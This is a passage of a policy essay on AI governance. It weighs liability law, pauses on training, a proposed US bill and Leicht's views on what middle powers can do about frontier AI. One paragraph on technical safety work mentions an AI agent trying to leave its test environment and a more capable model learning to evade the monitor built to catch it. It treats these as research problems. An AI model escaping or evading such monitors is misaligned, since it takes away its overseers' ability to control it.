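Vagueness counts against institution-building only if the alternatives are clearer. Liability law makes developers pay for the harm they cause, but its usual standard, that a company should take reasonable care, is about as vague as any AI principle. Although a court ends each case with a definite judgment, judges work out what reasonable care means one case at a time. They also depend on evidence about what the developer knew, which a capable testing body could supply.

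One advantage of liability is that courts already exist, and an injured person can sue without waiting for a regulator. Its main weakness is that it usually applies after the harm, and the largest harms may exceed what any company could pay. It has not been politically easier, either. Wallsten notes that California's SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for some harms, was vetoed, and that the EU withdrew its proposed directive on AI liability.

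*Technical work* often has the clearest products. A researcher can build a monitor that detects when an AI agent is trying to leave its test environment, then measure how many attempts it catches. Showing that a more capable model won't learn to evade the monitor is much harder, and somebody also has to make developers use it when it slows them down. Biological laboratories need both technical and institutional work, since engineers had to invent rooms that keep dangerous viruses from escaping, and other people have to make sure that scientists use them. Dafoe points out that the two kinds of work can also partly substitute for each other, because developers under less pressure to race have more time for safety, and better safety methods make a race less dangerous.

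Under a negotiated halt, developers would stop training more powerful models until they could show that doing so was safe. This is easy to state, but some organisation would have to define "more powerful", check for secret training and decide when to lift the halt. A bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, which Leicht describes in *Press Play To Continue*, would stop the construction of data centres, which is more visible than training. Leicht calls pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics". *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* disputes much of his case but sets out his reasons for thinking that AI is currently going fairly well. These include liberal democracies' control over the supply chain and the lack of a large stock of unused computing power that would let developers leap ahead after a pause.

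Whoever is right about that, the bill would require an institution to judge other countries' AI laws. According to a summary from Sanders's office, quoted in a discussion of *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, it would also ban exports of advanced AI chips to countries without laws that protect humanity from AI's dangers. The staff deciding which laws were good enough would need to understand both the laws and the technology.

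In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, raises a more damaging objection for governments outside the United States and China. He argues that "middle powers", roughly the advanced economies with no frontier developer of their own, can't steer how American and Chinese companies develop AI. If a European rule became burdensome, a developer could ask the US government to retaliate. He also thinks that trying to steer the companies makes safety look like a foreign attempt to restrain American industry and uses up influence that a country may need for its own interests.

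Leicht wrote this in January 2026, and the record since then is mixed. The European Commission has started to use its powers over American developers, but only to demand information, so it hasn't reached the point where he expects it to give way. The British institute lost access to new models in September at the White House's request, which fits his argument better.

Researchers also disagree about how far European rules reach. Schwab and colleagues summarise one argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and just write more documents for its European customers. Others reply that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so a developer that follows them in Europe in effect follows them everywhere. If that is correct, the EU has more influence than Leicht allows, at least over the companies that have signed the code.

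Leicht wants middle powers to prepare for AI they can't control. They could build defences against AI-assisted crime and terrorism, and plan for the possibility that income moves from their own workers to American companies. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, add that these countries can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. In a June 2026 interview, *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht also proposed that they jointly build their own frontier models. Reed, who interviewed him, reports that Leicht thinks this probably won't happen.

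Even if Leicht is right, these countries still need capable institutions, though with a different mandate. A government can't defend its hospitals against AI-assisted hacking without people who know what the newest models can do. *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have* (Chatham House, 2026) draws on earlier cyber crises to argue that such countries are stronger when they work together. A practical first step would be a shared team that tests models and sends its findings to the people who run hospitals and power grids. The team would not need a developer's permission to test any model that is on sale, or the power to fine a company in California.
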